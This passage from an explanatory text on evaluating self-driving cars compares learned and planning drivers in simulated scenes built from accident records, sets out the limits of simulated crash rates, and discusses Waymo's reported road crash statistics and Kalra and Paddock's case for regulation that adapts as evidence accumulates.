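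The tests compared three drivers: NavA3C, a reinforcement-learning agent; a planner that works out the likely consequences of its actions several steps ahead; and HyLEAP, which combines the two by letting a trained network guide the planner. The learned drivers trained on about 1,200 scenes of each scenario, and all three were tested on about 2,000 new ones. Pedestrians walked at 0.6 to 2 metres per second in training and at 0.25 to 2.85 in the test, and some followed zigzag paths.

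HyLEAP was the safest driver in five scenarios, the planner in three and NavA3C in only one. NavA3C had serious trouble in almost every scenario with pedestrians who crossed quickly just ahead of the car, or very slowly and far away. With the slow pedestrians, it often stopped correctly but set off again too soon. Most of these pedestrians were faster or slower than any in training, so NavA3C seems to have failed to extrapolate. The other two drivers did better in the same scenes, and even a basic controller that only reacts to what is in front of it was somewhat safer than NavA3C on average, so the scenes were not simply too hard.

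Basing scenes on accident records makes a test more relevant to real traffic. A random selection of street scenes might contain very few pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, while this test contained thousands. The test was simple in other respects. The car knew the exact position of every pedestrian in view, the pedestrians did not react to it, and every scene used the same 100-metre drive.

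A crash rate in these scenes is still not a crash rate on the road. Each scenario has about the same number of scenes, although some scenarios cause many more accidents than others. Weighting the results by each scenario's share of recorded accidents would improve the average, but those shares still aren't the frequencies in the formula above, because accident records include only collisions and leave out the far more common cases where a driver braked in time.

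Accident records also describe the mistakes of human drivers. A learned driver may fail where people rarely do, as when the models in Fail2Drive drove into roadworks because a sign or some cones were missing. A test that uses only accident records will miss such failures, so it should be run alongside tests with held-out layouts and unfamiliar objects.

### Crash rates on public roads

A road accident rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. By the end of October 2023, cars run by Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 7.14 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

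Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, took crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator and compared them with published rates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, based on only about three crashes, so the 95% range for the true rate is wide, at roughly 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles. As the earlier calculation predicts, a few million miles were enough to draw some conclusions about injuries but far too few to draw any about deaths.

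Waymo has since published figures based on many more crashes. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer), 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (87 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). The result for the most serious crashes is still based on the smallest counts, since these figures imply that about 58 were expected and about three took place.

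These figures show that a road crash rate can be measured. They describe a complete system of sensors, software and vehicles, so they can't be credited to reinforcement learning or any other single training method. They also aren't evidence of how a different policy that has only passed a simulated test would perform on the road.

Most developers put a trained operator behind the wheel before they let a car drive alone. This gives a team its first evidence of how real people react, at a lower risk, but each time the operator takes over, the team has to work out whether the car would have crashed. If the team uses a simulator to do this, the result again depends on assumptions about how people react.

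Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever methods developers use. They therefore recommend rules that can change as evidence accumulates. A regulator could, for instance, allow a small fleet on a limited set of streets after it passes simulated and closed-course tests, require the company to report every crash, and allow more cars only when the driving record supports it.
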